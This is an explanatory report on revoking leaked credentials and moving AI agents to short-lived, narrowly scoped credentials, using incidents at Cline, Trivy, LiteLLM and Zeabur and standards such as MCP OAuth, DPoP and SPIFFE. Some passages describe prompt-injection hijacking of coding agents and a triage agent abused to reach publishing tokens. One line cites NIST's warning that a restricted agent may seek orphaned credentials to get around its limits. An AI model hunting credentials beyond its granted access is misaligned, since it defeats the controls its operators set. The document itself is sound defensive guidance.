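The order of repairs therefore holds up better than the schedule. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC called for organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. In the example, the first five repairs take one person eleven and a half hours, more than twice as long as the fastest run against Zero Energy. Maya's company would do better to have two people start at once, one on the leaked token and one on the coding agent.

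## Revoking a credential and confirming that it is dead

To revoke a credential, someone has to change the issuer's record so that the issuer refuses it. The person handling the leaked publishing token therefore has to revoke it at the package registry. The registry accepts any token that matches its record of those it has issued, so anyone who copied this one can still publish with it after it is deleted from the public repository.

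The company behind LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and AI models, removed a leaked key without revoking it. On 27 May 2026, it accidentally published the master key for an internal tool that runs agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that staff soon overwrote the commit containing the key and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and published a malicious version of LiteLLM eleven days later.

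### The order of work

If nobody suspects theft, the aim is to replace the credential without breaking anything. For the key behind the nightly sales report, the steps are:

1. Find everything that uses the key. The inventory lists the known users, and the issuer's log may show others.
2. Choose between a staged replacement and immediate revocation. The report has to run tonight and the key is still secret, so a staged replacement fits.
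3. Create a new key with an expiry date and only the access the report needs, then switch every user of the old key to it.
4. Disable the old key at the issuer once the log shows that nothing has used it for a full cycle. For a nightly report this takes a day, and for a monthly one a month.
5. End any sessions and refresh tokens that came from the old key.
6. Delete the copies in settings files, shell profiles and containers, but keep one for the test.
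7. Try the old key, check that the service refuses it, and delete the last copy.
8. Watch the log for further attempts to use it.

A credential that nobody needs, such as the cloud key from the spring trial, requires no replacement, so the company can skip step three.

The first step is often the slowest. In the earlier example, revoking the departed developer's token took six hours because nobody knew what used it. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) links this uncertainty to GitGuardian's finding that most secrets confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later.

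Some issuers, including AWS, let an administrator deactivate a key without deleting it. If nobody can identify a key's users, deactivating it will show what breaks, and the administrator can turn it back on within minutes. This test may miss a job that runs once a quarter. It is also unsuitable for a key that somebody may have stolen, because turning the key back on would restore the thief's access.

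### Checking that the issuer refuses it

Cline, which makes a coding agent, skipped the test in step seven. In December 2025 it set up an AI agent in its build system to sort incoming GitHub issues, and the agent could run commands. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported on 1 January that a stranger could use the agent to reach Cline's publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the company did nothing until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials.

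Cline replaced its tokens for two code editor marketplaces, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token. Staff checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens and saw no active ones. The exposed token still worked but did not appear on that page.

Cline had revoked the wrong token, and on 17 February someone used the one that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token about eight hours later. OpenClaw was harmless, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware. To confirm a revocation, Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself or match its fingerprint rather than rely on a dashboard alone.

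Under RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens, a server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or did not recognise the one it received. An administrator who pastes the wrong string may therefore see a confirmation while the real token keeps working.

A better test is to send a harmless request, such as one for the account's name, with the old credential and then with the new one. The old credential should produce a login error and the new one should succeed. Without the second request, the tester could mistake maintenance downtime for a successful revocation. Some services cache approvals for several minutes, so the tester should repeat the request later and try any other service that accepted the credential. It's best to run these tests without an agent, because giving it the old secret could put new copies in its conversation history and logs.

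Automatic scanners can't replace this test. According to The Hacker News, GitGuardian found that teams miss 46% of critical secrets if they prioritise only those confirmed as valid. A key may still be active even if a scanner can't confirm that it works.

The log remains useful after the test. A refused attempt from one of the company's own machines probably means that step one missed a user. An attempt from an unknown address suggests that somebody else has a copy of the credential, and the company should check what that person did with it while it still worked.

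### When somebody may have stolen it

The company should disable the leaked publishing token at once and then find out what has stopped working. This will keep the build job from publishing a release for an hour or so, but it will also keep a thief from publishing one. A staged replacement would let both continue publishing until the switch was complete.

The order also matters when a thief may have several credentials. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the build system of Trivy, a security scanner. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, concedes in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that this replacement was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid.

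On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected existing version labels to code that stole credentials. The team contained the attack in about three hours, although one component stayed exposed for about twelve hours. On 22 March the attacker published malicious container images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

A missed credential, the timing of the replacement, or both could explain the attack of 19 March. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* says that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time, and that the attacker could therefore have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets as the team issued them. The copy of the advisory published by the security company Mondoo says this window lasted a few days.

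The attack then reached LiteLLM. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran in LiteLLM's build system, where it could read long-lived publishing credentials from environment variables. On 24 March someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff don't say when Trivy ran. If it ran on 19 March, LiteLLM had about four days to replace those credentials after Aqua published its guidance.

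The Trivy case suggests that after a suspected theft, an organisation should cut off every credential that can read or create others before it issues new ones. LiteLLM came close to this after the October attack. Wang reports that as soon as LiteLLM suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one account that it trusted. It then revoked the tokens for all its internal systems and suppliers. This stops nearly all work, so it would be excessive for Maya's company if a thief had only the publishing token, but reasonable if the thief had an administrator's access.

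The October attack also showed that response speed depends on who is available. The malicious release appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and staff noticed it shortly before 13:00. They had the Python package frozen by 13:23, but removing the container images took until 14:20 because they had to wake the people with access to that registry. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing AWS credentials stolen from users. Maya's company should have at least two people who can revoke credentials at each important issuer, with one of them reachable at night.

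### Access that remains

A revoked credential may already have been used to obtain others that still work. Sleuthifer's *Containment in Microsoft 365*, a guide for incident responders, warns that disabling an account and resetting its password does not evict an intruder, because tokens from an earlier sign-in may still work. In September 2026, the US standards institute NIST published guidance on protecting such tokens. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) explains that several systems may accept the same token, so an attacker may keep access elsewhere after defenders disable an account, replace a signing key or revoke a token.

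RFC 7009 recommends that an OAuth server that revokes a refresh token also revoke the access tokens from the same approval, if it can. A server that revokes an access token is allowed to revoke the refresh token as well, but doesn't have to. If Maya revokes only an access token, the application may therefore be able to use the refresh token to get a new one a minute later. She should withdraw the whole approval in the service's settings and then check that the refresh token fails too.

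Tool servers also hold tokens for other services. LiteLLM's master key gave access to an experimental platform where agents wrote code and opened pull requests. For this work, the platform stored a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and whose scope had not been narrowed. GitHub normally requires a second login step before sensitive actions, but Wang notes that tokens of this type bypass it.

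The attacker copied the GitHub token on 10 October. Revoking the master key after that date would not have been enough, because the attacker could use the token directly on GitHub. The attacker then ran build jobs that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. So when a company revokes access to a tool server that an intruder may have reached, it also has to revoke every token stored there.

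Agents also make it hard to find all the copies of a key. A tool server may have read its key into memory when it started, so editing the settings file has no effect until somebody restarts the server. Logs may hold copies too. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could write API keys in plain text to its spending logs and monitoring data. Winterford and colleagues note that backups may also hold copies, since many companies back up the folders that contain agents' settings files.

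These copies are harmless once the issuer refuses the key, so the company disables the key before clearing them. If it cleared them first, a copy in an overlooked backup would still work until the key was disabled. Clearing still helps because an old key left in a settings file can cause confusing failures and may set off a false alarm in the next scan.

If a tool keeps working after the company revokes a credential, the revocation may still have succeeded. With the community-built Atlassian server, for example, the agent's requests may continue to succeed because the server was already using an old password instead of the revoked credential. The test in step seven therefore has to use the revoked credential directly, and the company should also find out how the agent still has access.

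Closing a person's account may break automations that depend on it, or leave the person's tokens working, as happened with Karim's. It's safer to list the tokens before closing the account, move any needed automation to its own identity, and then test whether the remaining tokens still work after the account is closed. Winterford and colleagues recommend OAuth logins that belong to the application, because these keep working when an administrator's account is closed.

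### Revocation on the supplier's side

Some credentials are out of the customer's reach. In *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, Heaton (2026) counts six providers of hosting, databases and AI tools that disclosed between 14 and 21 October 2026 that secrets had leaked.

Railway, which hosts applications, warned that an intruder may have obtained its customers' environment variables, some of them in decrypted form, and told every customer to replace all of them. Railway could not do this for them because other services had issued most of the keys. Customers had to search each application's settings for keys unless they had an up-to-date inventory to work through.

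The weak point at Zeabur, a smaller hosting company, was a set of internal administrator tokens that had no expiry date and that nobody had changed since January 2024. Zeabur missed them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August. In mid-October, an intruder used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Customers could not revoke Zeabur's own tokens, so their best protection was to remove keys they no longer needed from Zeabur and revoke those keys with the services that issued them.

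Maya's company can revoke the former bug tracker supplier's token itself, because the tracker issued it. If a supplier issued the credential or created its own login to the company's systems, the company should ask the supplier to confirm in writing which credentials it revoked and when, and then test whatever it can from its own side. The company should also expect late warnings. TiDB Cloud, a database service, disclosed on 19 October that somebody had copied internal data between 9 September and 7 October, so some customers learned of the theft 40 days after it began.

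### How a revocation spreads between services

Many services check tokens themselves and never contact the issuer, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

One remedy is introspection, in which a service queries the issuer to check whether a token is still active. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release added introspection to its gateway for MCP servers, so that another gateway can check LiteLLM's session tokens. Because introspection adds a request to each check, a service may cache the result for a few minutes, and a revoked token could keep working until the service queries the issuer again.

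Shared security signals go in the other direction, from the issuer to the services, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for them. Suppose Maya leaves the company and an administrator disables her account at the identity provider, the system through which staff log in. The provider sends the bug tracker a signed message that identifies Maya and the event, such as the end of her session. The tracker verifies the signature, finds her sessions and closes them without waiting for her tokens to expire.

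The identity provider and the tracker must both support the standard and be connected before anything goes wrong. The tracker also controls how it responds to the message. It might close Maya's browser sessions but leave the API keys she created there active, because the identity provider never issued them. A message about Karim would not have affected his service account's token.

Agents with their own accounts would fit this system better. South suggests managing agents through single sign-on and SCIM, a standard that lets an identity provider create and remove accounts in other services. A company could then retire an agent in one place, and each connected service would remove the agent's account. In Kolhe (2026), *AI Security*, an Okta employee sets the goal of removing access across all systems within seconds. Connected services might achieve this, but if a personal access token had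 been pasted into a settings file, someone would still have to revoke it at the issuer.

### Which check would have caught the failures

| Case | Attempted clean-up | What kept working | Next known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 9 February 2026 | npm publishing token | 8 days later |
| Trivy, first attempt | 1 March 2026 | Credentials that Aqua does not name | 18 days later |
| Trivy, second attempt | 19 March 2026 | Access that Aqua does not specify | 3 days later |
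| LiteLLM | Soon after 27 May 2026 | Master key to the agent platform | About 136 days later |
| Zeabur | August 2026 | Internal administrator tokens | 6 to 11 weeks later |

Cline and LiteLLM knew which credentials they had to revoke, so trying each one afterward would have exposed the mistake. Testing would not have helped Zeabur, because the token was missing from its inventory. Zeabur needed a better inventory, and Trivy may have needed one too. Comparing a company's inventory with the issuer's list of active credentials would catch many omissions, although the issuer's list can also be incomplete, as it was for Cline.

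These cases show that several weeks without known misuse are poor evidence that a revocation worked. After four such months, LiteLLM's staff could easily have believed that the leak was no longer a threat. The cases can't show how often revocations fail, since a company has little reason to publish a post-mortem when one succeeds.

### Measures of completion

The most useful measure is the time from the event that ended the need for the credential or exposed it, such as a cancelled contract or a leak, to the first test in which the credential is refused. The result depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. Cline's npm page suggested that revocation was complete on 9 February, but the actual revocation came eight days later, 47 days after Khan's report.

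The measure also has to include unfinished cases. Suppose Maya's company sets out to revoke ten credentials. Nine stop working within a day, but the tenth still works after 100 days. The average time for completed revocations remains at most one day until the tenth stops working. The company should report the median time and the age of the oldest open case.

The company can also track two percentages. The first is the percentage of credentials identified as unneeded that still work. If the company identified 20 in September and 3 still work at the end of October, the figure is 15%. The second is the percentage of active credentials that have no owner, where an owner is someone who can explain the credential and has permission to revoke it.

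Published figures are of little use for setting targets. GitGuardian's 64% figure for secrets from 2022 covers leaked credentials, not unneeded ones. Kolhe reports that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets, but doesn't describe the survey. He also reports, citing OWASP, that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, but he gives no sample or method, so that figure shouldn't serve as a benchmark.

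Official standards mostly don't fix a deadline for revoking credentials. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired or no longer have a user, within a period that each organisation sets. The rules for public website certificates are stricter and require the issuer to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that its private key has been compromised.

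Even 24 hours would be too slow for revoking the publishing token, because the thief who attacked LiteLLM's users was testing their credentials within five hours. Maya's company could aim to revoke credentials within one hour when a dangerous one leaks, one day when a person leaves, and one week when it drops a tool. The week allows for the time the company may need to find out what else depends on the tool's credential, but if there is any sign of theft, the company should revoke it within an hour.

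## Replacing standing credentials with short-lived, narrow ones

A revocation deadline only helps once somebody notices that a credential has leaked or that nobody needs it. Maya's company would have fewer credentials to watch if more of them expired automatically, permitted only the current task, or worked on only one machine. Several existing technologies do part of this, but none covers every service, so the company has to choose a suitable replacement for each credential.

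### Keeping the key away from the agent

The least disruptive change is to move the existing key into a secret vault, which stores keys centrally and gives each key to programs that can prove they are entitled to it. The key is no longer in a settings file, where a backup may copy it, and the company can rotate it in one place. But if the vault puts the key into the agent's environment, a malicious install script can still read it.

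A broker never gives the key to the agent at all. Suppose Maya's agent wants a build log from GitHub:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker without a token.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether its rules allow the request.
3. The broker adds the GitHub token and forwards the request.
4. GitHub replies, and the broker returns the build log to the agent.

When a broker holds the token and makes requests for the agent, injected text can't make the model reveal the token, because the model never receives it. A script that searches the laptop where the agent runs won't find the token either, as long as the broker runs on another machine or under another user account. The broker can also refuse requests that the token permits, such as every request to start a build, which GitHub's `repo` scope allows.

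Ganesan considers this a partial fix, because the stored secrets are still bearer tokens and brokers follow no common standard. A broker also collects many keys in one place, so a break-in there could be as damaging as the one at LiteLLM's agent platform.

The agent also needs a way to log in to the vault or broker. If it uses another permanent key in a settings file, that key creates the same problem. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product, now accepts a short-lived workload identity (explained later in this section) instead of a permanent key.

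### OAuth under the current MCP rules

The July 2026 version of MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Tabata counts six authorization changes in this version of MCP and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. They mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents.

The most useful rule for limiting the damage from a stolen token is to restrict each token to one server, called its audience. The host application must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. A token leaked from the bug tracker's server is then useless at the chat server. Model Context Protocol states that this works only when the authorization server supports it.

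Desktop programs can't reliably keep a secret of their own, so the authorization server must also replace a desktop program's refresh token each time the program uses it. A copied refresh token then stops working once the real program renews its access, but a thief who uses it first gets a new one. Short lifetimes for access tokens are recommended but not required.

The scope of an agent's credential depends heavily on the server's developer. When a server refuses the agent's first request, it can list the scopes that the request needs. Under the Model Context Protocol, if the server lists none, the host should request every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum, but if the developer includes every scope, each new agent will receive all of them.

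Zhou and colleagues found that real servers often don't fully follow the rules, so a supplier's statement that it "supports OAuth" is weak evidence of safety. Even a correct server lets the individual user decide whether to grant access. Maya approved the bug tracker connector, and her employer had no say.

### One request through the employer's identity provider

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits a different service. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a draft standard, uses token exchange to give an employer some control over which services a program can access. (A JWT is a signed piece of data that a service can check.) *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), builds on ID-JAG so that a security team can set the policy for every MCP server in one place.

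Suppose Maya asks her agent, Claude, to find the bug report behind a failing build. The report is in the bug tracker, which runs its own MCP server.

1. Maya signs in to Claude through her company's identity provider that morning. Claude receives an identity token that names her.
2. Claude sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the bug tracker.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. Maya belongs to the web shop team, which may read bug reports through Claude, so it returns an ID-JAG. This short-lived signed grant names Maya, Claude, the tracker and the permitted scope.
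4. Claude presents the grant to the tracker's authorization server, which checks that it came from the identity provider registered for Maya's company. According to Anthropic, it also verifies the signature, the intended recipient, the application, the expiry time and a unique number.
5. The authorization server gives Claude an access token for the tracker.
6. Claude calls the tracker's MCP server with that token and gets the bug report.

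Maya never sees a consent screen for the tracker. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that an administrator can approve the access at the identity provider instead.

The main benefit is easier offboarding. If Maya moves to another team, an administrator removes her from the web shop group, and the identity provider refuses Claude's next request. The current access token still works until it expires, as would a refresh token if the tracker had issued one. The company can also drop the tracker for everyone by changing one policy instead of searching every laptop.

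But the final access token is normally still a bearer token. Ganesan adds that the grant depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the machine or the agent's key. A nightly job that runs with nobody logged in needs another method. The policy also doesn't affect tokens that staff have already pasted into settings files, such as the one Karim left behind.

### Tying a token to a key

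Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token harder to use. The host creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When the host requests a token, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every later request, the host sends a short proof, signed with the private key, that contains the address it is calling and the time. The service accepts the token only with a fresh proof signed by the matching key.

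Someone who copies the token from a log or an old backup therefore can't use it. In the Drift theft, DPoP could have made the stolen tokens useless, but only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. A private key in a file beside the token gives little protection, because the same malware can take both.

DPoP also has no effect on injected text. A hijacked agent still has its key, so its requests carry valid proofs.

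### Identity for unattended software

Workload identity gives a credential to a running program after checking what the program is. The best-known standard is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). For the nightly sales report, it could work like this:

1. A SPIFFE service inspects the report's process, for example to see which container image it started from.
2. If the process matches a registered description, the service gives it a short-lived certificate or token.
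3. The report presents this to the cloud provider, which the company has configured to trust the SPIFFE service.
4. The cloud provider returns a temporary credential that can read the sales figures.

With short-lived credentials, the company no longer has a permanent key to lose or forget. Among the standards they reviewed, Otsuka and colleagues rate only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work as ready, and only for identity. SPIFFE proves that the expected program is running, but it doesn't determine what the program may do. A container with the right image can still run an agent that has just read a malicious bug report. Ganesan also finds that workload identity works poorly on developers' laptops and doesn't provide for a person's approval.

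The Internet Engineering Task Force's AIMS draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, combines workload identity with OAuth and revocation signals. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its security sections were unfinished, and Ganesan still listed the draft as a work in progress in November.

### Releasing packages without a stored token

Trusted publishing applies a similar idea to package registries. A maintainer tells npm once which repository and workflow may publish a package. At each release, the build system gives the workflow a signed statement of its identity. npm checks the statement against the maintainer's rule and issues a temporary publishing credential.

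This would eliminate the publishing token in a public repository, the most urgent item on the company's earlier list of repairs. It would also leave no npm token on the developers' machines for a worm such as Shai-Hulud to steal.

Short-lived credentials wouldn't necessarily have protected Nx, because the publishing workflow that the attacker started on an altered branch might still have obtained one. The company should therefore limit which branches can publish and have a person approve each release.

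SPIFFE and trusted publishing both replace a stored key with a rule about whom to trust, and such rules can become stale too. If a company abandons a repository but leaves the npm rule that trusts it in place, anyone who takes over the repository may be able to publish the package. An inventory that lists only keys won't include these rules.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator in November 2026 to deal with all four failure classes together. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. A passkey's private key stays on the person's device, and the website stores only the matching public key. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because each login requires a person's gesture.

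In the proposal, a separate program holds the agent's keys in the computer's security hardware. The agent can ask it to sign a request but never receives a private key. For Maya's agent and GitHub, the process would be:

1. The authenticator creates a key that works only for GitHub and supplies evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
2. Maya reads a plain-language mandate on her phone and signs it with her own passkey. It might let the agent change branches in the web shop repository until Friday, but require approval for a release.
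3. When the agent wants to change a branch, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. GitHub verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.
4. When the agent wants to publish a release, the authenticator first sends the exact action to Maya's phone. Her approval covers that one action, and nobody can reuse it.

The software that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live network connection, so an attacker can't use injected text to get a signature for an impostor's site. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second mandate can't be broader than the first. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each request, including the agent, the mandate and the result. With this record, Maya's company could tell her actions on GitHub from her agent's.

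Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements of performance, usability or deployment. The paper compares the design with five past incidents and concludes that it would have blocked Comment and Control, Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the GitHub MCP demonstration and a group of attacks on coding agents. Ganesan describes these as qualitative judgments.

Some of them look optimistic. The Nx malware would have found nothing to steal only if every service its victims used had switched to the new method. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, the user might just as easily have signed a mandate for every repository.

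Malicious code on the same machine is another problem. The authenticator is meant to sign only for programs it launched and their descendants, but when Maya's agent installs a package, the install script is one of those descendants. The script couldn't copy the key, but it might get signatures for anything the mandate allows without approval. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't prove which program requested a signature, and suggests running agents in small virtual machines.

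### The options compared

The ratings below follow from how each option works and, where it gives one, from Ganesan's assessment.

| Option | Ambient bearer secrets | Controls inside the agent | Over-broad scope | Missing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Partly: the key leaves the file but reaches the agent | No | No | No |
| Broker | Mostly: the agent never holds the key | Yes, if it runs separately | Partly: its rules can be narrower than the key | Partly: the broker's log can separate agents |
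| OAuth under MCP | Partly: a token works for one server and may expire soon | Partly: the service enforces the scope | Partly: depends on the server and user | Partly: the token can identify the application |
| ID-JAG | Partly: the result is normally a bearer token | Partly: the employer sets the policy elsewhere | Partly: the employer can limit the scope | Mostly: the grant names the user and application |
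| DPoP | Yes, if nobody can copy the private key | No | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Mostly: there is no stored key | No | No | Partly: it names the program, not the person |
| Trusted publishing | Mostly: there is no stored publishing key | Partly: the registry checks the workflow | Mostly: the credential is only for publishing | Partly: it names the workflow |
| Agent Authenticator (design only) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the mandate is narrow | Yes |

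Ganesan argues that no existing mechanism addresses all four classes. That seems right for each mechanism alone, but a company can combine them. A broker outside the agent could hold a DPoP key and request access through the employer's identity provider, which would cover most of the table without a new protocol. The Agent Authenticator is largely such a combination, with hardware evidence and signed mandates added.

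Companies would want more direct tests of these measures. Parakhin tested limits on a credential's lifetime and number of uses only in simulation. Zhou and colleagues tested real OAuth servers for flaws, which doesn't show how many thefts OAuth prevents. In a more useful trial, researchers would give similar agents either standing keys or one of these replacements, attack both groups in the same way, and compare the damage and the number of failed tasks.

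### What adoption costs

Using an employer's identity provider takes cooperation from several companies. According to Model Context Protocol, enterprise-managed authorization is useful only when the identity provider, the host application and the server's authorization server work together. The host must also support it explicitly, and it is never on by default. If Maya's company uses twelve tools and only three support it, the other nine still need their own credentials.

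Users may welcome the change where the parts work together. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Tom Moor of Linear, which makes an issue tracker, calls the automatic setup of connectors "pretty magical", though endorsements in a launch announcement aren't a good guide to the effort involved.

Many organisations are far from using short-lived, narrow credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. For organisations that share keys, giving each agent its own would already be progress.

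Maya's company doesn't have to replace all its credentials at once. Trusted publishing is a good place to start because it replaces a dangerous credential and can be quick to adopt, as it was for Nx. The sales report can use its cloud provider's workload identity, so the company doesn't have to run SPIFFE itself. The coding agent needs a narrower token now, whichever login method it gets later.

Each replacement also leaves an old key behind. If the company moves the sales report to workload identity but doesn't revoke the old key, that key becomes a stale credential.

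Some services accept only a static key. Suppose the web shop's shipping company gives each customer one key that never expires and can both track parcels and order new deliveries. Maya's company can keep the key in a broker that lets the agent only track parcels. It should also rotate the key on a schedule, watch for unexpected orders, and ask the shipping company to accept the key only from the broker's network address. Without that restriction, a thief who gets the key from the shipping company's own systems could still use it.

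Ganesan's design includes a similar fallback. The authenticator obtains the old kind of token through a broker and never shows it to the model, but records the action as low-assurance. The company could use that record to decide which suppliers to press for better credentials.

### Objections

If someone hijacks an agent during its task, narrower permissions can limit the damage, but a short-lived token cannot. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let an application request something as specific as permission to comment on one bug report. The post also mentions Transaction Tokens, an unfinished standard for carrying the details of a request from one agent or service to the next, so that authority can be narrowed at each step. Neither helps if the harmful action is one the agent has permission to take.

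Narrow permissions are hard to set for software that chooses its own actions. A company can start with read access and let the agent request more when a service rejects a call. MCP supports this, but the permissions accumulate, so each new task should begin with a new, narrow token. Logs from earlier tasks can also show which permissions the agent used, though they help less with rare tasks. The company has to accept that a narrow token will sometimes make the agent fail.

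NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may look for orphaned credentials to get around its limits. This is a good reason to delete those credentials before restricting an active agent, or at the same time.

People get used to clicking "allow" on approval requests. NIST compares this with attacks that send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. Ganesan concedes that his design risks the same fatigue and needs user studies. The best remedy is to ask rarely. If Maya's agent makes 200 calls a day and needs approval only for the two that publish releases, she has a reasonable chance of reading both requests. A prompt at three in the morning, when nobody is releasing anything, would also be a useful warning. NIST suggests that people could approve a plan for the whole task in advance. This would reduce the number of prompts but require people to foresee what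 the agent will do.

Relying on one issuer is riskier in some ways than using scattered keys. An intruder who controls the identity provider might gain access to every connected service, an attack Ganesan leaves out of his threat model. An outage would also stop agents as their tokens expired. Many companies already accept this dependence for staff logins, and a central issuer is easier to monitor than keys on hundreds of laptops. Services can also limit the damage from an intruder, because an MCP server still applies its own policy when a token is valid, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A company could require separate approval at the service for its most dangerous actions. Keeping permanent emergency keys for outages would be risky, because they would be easy to forget.

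### Where official work stands

NIST has described the problem but has not yet demonstrated a complete solution. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working demonstrations with industry, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February 2026. The paper consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, whether it should depend on particular hardware, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

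The 27 August post, which draws on the public comments, advises giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also argues that existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE already allow short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, so organisations need not wait for new standards. Consumer agents are harder to manage because a company may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

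On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised more specific guidance on protecting tokens from misuse. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NIST issued it jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The guidance covers cloud identity tokens in general, not just those that agents use. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on agents.

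*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as "planned" and reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses.
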